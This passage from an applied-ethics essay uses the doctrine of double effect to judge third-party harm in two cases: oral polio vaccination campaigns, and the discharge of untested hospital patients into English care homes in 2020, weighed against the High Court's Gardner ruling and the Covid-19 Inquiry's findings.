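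Such a plan looks uncomfortably similar to relying on children's chickenpox to protect adults, but there are two important differences. The contact herself becomes immune to a dangerous disease, whereas a child with chickenpox gains nothing from boosting an adult's immunity. The vaccine virus also rarely makes anyone ill, while nearly every child with chickenpox has several days of fever and rash.

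McMahan's revised doctrine would therefore treat the two policies differently, because an intended infection with the vaccine virus is very unlikely to harm a contact significantly. Quinn's account is stricter. If officials deliberately involve contacts in the campaign by infecting them, and one becomes paralysed as a result, this looks like direct agency, provided that it violates one of her rights.

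She may well have such a right, because nobody asked for her consent. If a mother refuses the oral polio vaccine for her daughter, a playmate may still pass the vaccine virus to the girl. Where wild polio is common, officials can reply that this infection was in the daughter's interest, because she was likely to catch wild polio, which is far worse. They cannot say this to a man with a weakened immune system in a country without wild polio. He is at greater risk than most people from the vaccine virus, and he gains little from the campaign.

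A health ministry can use the drops without relying on the virus to spread. It might choose them because they are cheap, volunteers can give them, and they produce strong immunity in the gut, and regard any immunity among contacts as a bonus. We could tell which attitude a ministry has from how it plans for children who miss the campaign. A ministry that sends teams back to find them is not depending on the spread, whereas one that sets a lower coverage target because it expects the virus to immunize the children it misses is treating their infections as a means.

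The British government has accepted a duty to some of these third parties. Its vaccine damage compensation scheme covers people severely disabled by polio after taking the drops or after contact with someone who had taken them.

### Drops or injections?

Whether the drops are justified depends mostly on the alternatives, which differ in what they can achieve as well as in their risks.

| Vaccine | Spreads to contacts? | Can it cause paralysis? | How well does it stop the virus spreading through the gut? |
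|---|---|---|---|
| Older oral vaccine | Yes | Yes, in about 1 in 2.7 million doses, and through vaccine-derived outbreaks | Well |
| nOPV2 (type 2 only) | Yes | Much less often, though some outbreaks have started from it | Well |
| Injected vaccine | No | No | Poorly |

The injected vaccine protects recipients from paralysis, but they can still carry poliovirus in their gut and pass it on. It also costs more and requires someone trained to give injections. During an outbreak in a crowded town with bad sanitation, a campaign that used only injections could leave the virus spreading among unvaccinated children. A ministry can therefore have a good reason to use the oral vaccine, even though it is riskier.

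Rough arithmetic shows how strong that reason can be. Suppose that without any vaccine, 10 million children would all catch wild polio. At one case of paralysis per 200 infections, it would paralyse 50,000 of them. Giving each child three doses of the older drops, 30 million in all, would cause about 11 cases of vaccine-associated paralysis. Even someone who thought that paralysing one child was as bad as failing to protect 4,000 others from paralysis would have to accept the campaign. This calculation leaves out vaccine-derived outbreaks, which are more likely the more children the campaign misses.

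The same calculation gives a different result once wild polio is gone. The United States had its last outbreak of domestic wild polio in 1979. Over the next twenty years, the oral vaccine paralysed about eight Americans a year, some of whom had never taken it but caught the virus from someone who had, and it caused nearly all the country's polio cases. The United States did not switch completely to the injected vaccine until 2000.

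The delay had some justification, because travellers could have brought wild polio back and the drops gave better protection against its spread. But after a stronger injected vaccine became available in 1987, it was harder to justify eight cases of paralysis a year by the money saved and the injections children were spared. The paralysis was still a side effect throughout those twenty years, but the benefit that was supposed to justify it became much smaller and the safer alternative improved.

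A partial solution, which the United States used in the late 1990s, is to give children injected polio vaccine before their first oral drops. The injection protects a child from the vaccine virus in the drops, but it does much less for her unvaccinated contacts because she can still shed that virus. A government that reports only the fall in paralysis among vaccinated children could therefore appear to meet the minimisation requirement while leaving most of the risk to third parties in place.

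### Fighting vaccine-derived polio with more vaccine

Type 2 polio is the hardest case. Wild type 2 virus no longer exists, and in 2016 countries removed type 2 from their routine oral vaccine because the vaccine was by then the only source of type 2 disease. But type 2 vaccine virus was still circulating in some places. Children born after the change had no gut immunity to it, and outbreaks grew. Of the 245 vaccine-derived cases in the WHO figures for 2025, 227 were type 2.

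Stopping these outbreaks requires immunity in the gut, so health workers respond with live type 2 vaccine. The outbreak ends if they reach nearly every child, but if they reach too few, the vaccine virus can spread among unvaccinated people and eventually start another outbreak, perhaps in a neighbouring country that had no say in the campaign. In 2022 a vaccine-derived type 2 virus paralysed a young unvaccinated man in New York State, where nobody had used the live vaccine for more than twenty years.

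The minimisation requirement can therefore favour a larger campaign, even though it uses more of a risky vaccine, because a small, poorly organised campaign can be worse for third parties. A ministry that decides to use the drops owes it to people outside the campaign to vaccinate thoroughly. To reduce the harm, it should be willing to pay to find the children whom earlier teams missed.

nOPV2 makes the choice easier, because it achieves much the same protection with less danger. When supplies were short, a ministry might have had to decide between using the older vaccine at once and waiting for the new one while an outbreak spread. That excuse should become rarer. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Polio News* (2026) reports that a second manufacturer, India's Biological E, has received WHO approval and expects to make 600 million doses a year. The Initiative is the international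 partnership that leads the campaign against polio.

Even the new vaccine is meant to be temporary. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Annual Report* describes an eventual end to all oral polio vaccination, which would remove the long-term risk of vaccine-derived outbreaks. The WHO's *Statement of the Forty-fourth Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) gives 2028 as the target for stopping type 2 outbreaks. Ending oral vaccination before the last vaccine viruses have died out would repeat the problem of 2016. So part of the case for continuing to use the drops now is that doing so helps make it safe to stop, and the case would be much weaker without a credible plan for stopping.

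### Emptying hospitals in March 2020

The care-home policy began with a fear that COVID-19 would overwhelm English hospitals. Landmark Chambers' *Divisional Court hands down judgment in judicial review of Government's Covid-19 policy* traces the discharge policy to a letter about freeing beds that NHS England sent on 17 March 2020. Detailed requirements for hospitals followed two days later, and on 2 April the government issued guidance to care homes on admitting patients.

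About 25,000 people went from English hospitals to care homes between 17 March and 15 April, according to a summary of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's findings on social care by the mathematician Yates (2026). Many left untested because there were too few tests. Under the April guidance, patients did not need a negative result before admission to a home. The government did not say until 15 April that hospitals should test everyone going to a care home.

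Most of the people already living in these homes were old and frail, and few could have protected themselves. About 20,000 care-home residents in England died from COVID-19 in the first wave, according to the High Court's judgment in *R (Gardner and Harris) v Secretary of State* (2022).

It is much less clear how many of them died because of the discharges. Guthrie, Comas-Herrera and colleagues (2022) explain in *Consensus statement on the association between the discharge of patients from hospitals* that discharges were a real danger because they connect two places where staff have close physical contact with the people they look after, and any infected person who enters a care home could start an outbreak. But staff could also bring the virus in from the community, where it was already widespread that March.

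The economist Paton (2026), in *The Covid Inquiry has a care home blindspot*, argues that the evidence against the discharges is weak. He cites research from England and Wales that attributed only a very small proportion of outbreaks or deaths to transfers from hospital, and thinks staffing and quality of care mattered more. One analysis by Public Health England, the government's health protection agency at the time, linked 97 of 5,882 outbreaks (1.6%) between January and October 2020 to infections that residents had probably caught in hospital.

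This share is probably an underestimate for the weeks that matter most, because the analysis relied on positive laboratory tests and many patients discharged in March and early April were not tested. If a discharged patient without symptoms brought the virus into a home, the first person to test positive there might have been a carer she infected, and the outbreak would not have been counted as coming from a hospital. Even if the true share were several times larger, most outbreaks would still have had another cause.

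The Inquiry did not estimate how many infections resulted from the missing isolation advice, according to EconoTimes' *UK Covid-19 Inquiry Finds Isolation Gap in Care Home Transfers* (2026). The reported figure of more than 43,000 deaths involving COVID-19 in care homes covers the whole UK until July 2022, so it is not a count of deaths from the transfers.

If Paton is right, the policy did less harm than many people believed, which would matter in judging its results. But this would not show that officials acted reasonably, because they had no such studies in March 2020. They knew that care-home residents were exceptionally vulnerable to respiratory viruses and that thousands of untested patients were being sent to live with those residents.

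### Were the care homes sacrificed?

In a closing statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), bereaved families said that protecting the NHS "came at the cost of sacrificing care and nursing homes". Officials planned to free hospital beds, and the beds would have become free even if no patient had been carrying the virus. Outbreaks in care homes could only hinder the plan, by sending more sick people to hospital. The accusation is therefore mistaken if it means that officials used residents' infections to save the health service.

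The families could also mean that officials let residents suffer terrible harm for other people's benefit. This may well be true, even if the infections were a side effect. Dementia Community's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry publishes report on the care sector (Module 6)* quotes a statement on the report by the Inquiry's chair, Heather Hallett, who said that the effort to shield hospitals had in some cases harmed the people who received care and those who provided it.

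The same closing statement repeats a more troubling suggestion by a Professor Banerjee, who wondered whether the policies had the effect of protecting the NHS from people in social care. If officials discouraged homes from sending sick residents to hospital in order to keep beds free, a resident's infection would still be a side effect, but her lack of hospital treatment would be a means, because keeping her out would be what saved the bed. A complete defence of the government would therefore have to consider the two policies separately.

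On Quinn's account, harm to the discharged patients would count as direct agency, because the hospital moved them to free their beds, but harm to the existing residents would not. This difference seems to matter little here. A resident who caught the virus from a new arrival next door had at least as strong a complaint as a patient who caught it after moving in, and he had less to do with the hospital's need for beds.

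### An alternative that freed as many beds

Matt Hancock, then health secretary, defended the policy to the Inquiry in 2025. The Independent reports him as saying that nobody had yet shown him an available alternative that would have saved more lives. If the alternative is to keep the patients in hospital after they no longer needed treatment, he may be right. They would have occupied beds that others might have needed, and some would have caught the virus on the wards. The Inquiry accepted that hospitals needed the beds, according to Yates.

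We can also compare outcomes with and without isolation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 4% of the 25,000 patients, or 1,000 people, carried the virus without symptoms. One in five of them would start an outbreak if they mixed freely with other residents, but one in twenty would if staff kept them apart for 14 days.

| Policy | Beds freed | Outbreaks started by these patients |
|---|---|---|
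| Keep the patients in hospital | 0 | 0 |
| Discharge them without isolation | 25,000 | 200 |
| Discharge them and isolate them | 25,000 | 50 |

Hancock's defence compares the first two rows, but Walzer's minimisation requirement is about the last two. Isolation would have freed the same number of beds for hospital patients while protecting the residents.

Two weeks of isolation in a room is hard on anyone, and some people with dementia cannot understand why they have to stay there. Homes would also have needed extra staff, protective equipment and suitable rooms. Yates reports that governments did not know which homes could isolate people safely and had no other places ready. In 2016, the Cygnus planning exercise had identified the need to plan social-care capacity, but that work was still unfinished when the pandemic began.

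Kamm's idea of an innocent threat helps to explain who should have carried this burden. A newly discharged patient who may have the virus is not to blame for it, but she is the one who might harm the others. It is fairer to ask her to spend two weeks apart than to ask every other resident to accept a risk of death, as long as the government pays for her care during that time. Many homes were then turning relatives away for safety. Visits were also dangerous, but it is hard to defend keeping out a resident's daughter while admitting an untested stranger to the next room without precautions.

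Care homes might have protected their residents by refusing admissions, but official policy made this harder. Some managers felt they could not refuse, and the Inquiry found that the wording of the guidance could falsely reassure them that they could safely take patients who had the virus. Garden Court North Chambers' *Covid-19 Inquiry Module 6 hears about forced discharging of hospital patients* quotes Helen Whately, then the care minister, as saying that homes told her in late March that patients with COVID-19 were being "sort of forced on them". She said that before the April guidance came out, she had asked many questions about whether homes could cope.

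### What the High Court decided

Cathy Gardner and Fay Harris, whose fathers died in care homes in the spring of 2020, challenged the policies in court. In April 2022 two judges found that the March discharge policy and the April guidance were partly unlawful.

The Quarterly Medical Law Review's *R (Gardner) v Secretary of State for Health [2022] EWHC 967 (Admin)* (2023) explains that the judges found the policies irrational because they did not advise care homes to keep new arrivals without symptoms apart from other residents for 14 days, so far as practicable, unless they had tested negative. Moving patients to free up hospital beds was not in itself irrational. Press reports made the ruling sound broader. Local Government Lawyer's *Covid guidance on discharge of hospital patients to care homes* began by saying that a policy of letting patients leave for care homes without testing was unlawful.

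Applying double effect would lead to a similar conclusion, although the judges relied on public law. The discharges had an acceptable aim that did not depend on anyone's infection, and the need for beds was a serious reason for them. The policy fails because officials omitted a precaution that would have protected residents while still freeing the beds.

The Inquiry's *Care Sector (Module 6) Report* (2026), published in October, reached a similar view. By Yates's account, it called it a "significant omission" that England, Wales and Northern Ireland did not advise isolating everyone discharged into care homes. The Inquiry thought that by mid-March 2020 there was already enough evidence that people without symptoms might spread the virus to justify caution. Scotland gave the advice earlier, which makes it harder to argue that nobody could have thought of it at the time.

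Responsibility was also divided. The judges dismissed the claim against NHS England because, as Conventus Law explains, they held the health secretary and Public Health England responsible for proper arrangements for admission to care homes. So NHS England, which asked hospitals to free the beds, was not responsible for protecting residents when the patients arrived. Dividing responsibility this way predictably leads officials to overlook side effects, since each can do his own job well while the harm falls within somebody else's. If the government as a whole has a duty to minimise harm, it has to make sure that someone is responsible for protecting care home residents.

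### A harm that nobody weighed

The judgment also raises a problem that does not arise for the tactical bomber, who knows about the hospital beside his target. 11KBW (2022), a set of barristers' chambers with members in the case, reports that the court declared the two policies unlawful because the health secretary had failed to take into account the risk to residents from people without symptoms. If he did not consider that risk, he did not foresee the resulting infections in the way the doctrine usually assumes.

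It would be absurd if failing to think about the harm improved his position. A pilot who bombs a factory without checking the map is no easier to excuse than one who sees a hospital on it and decides that destroying the factory justifies the harm. Mangan's fourth condition requires a proportionately grave reason for *permitting* the harm, and someone who has not thought about a harm has no reason for permitting it. The Inquiry's finding about the evidence in mid-March makes it difficult for him to argue that he could not have been expected to think of it.

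On FitzPatrick's version of the doctrine, whether a policy is permissible depends only on whether a sufficient justification was available, so a careless minister can choose a permissible policy by luck. This may be right about the discharges themselves, since the need for beds could justify moving people whatever the minister had considered. But that need could not justify leaving out the advice on isolation, because the discharges would have freed just as many beds if the new arrivals had been isolated. A defender could reply that some homes had no suitable rooms or too few staff, but the judges required isolation only where it was practicable.
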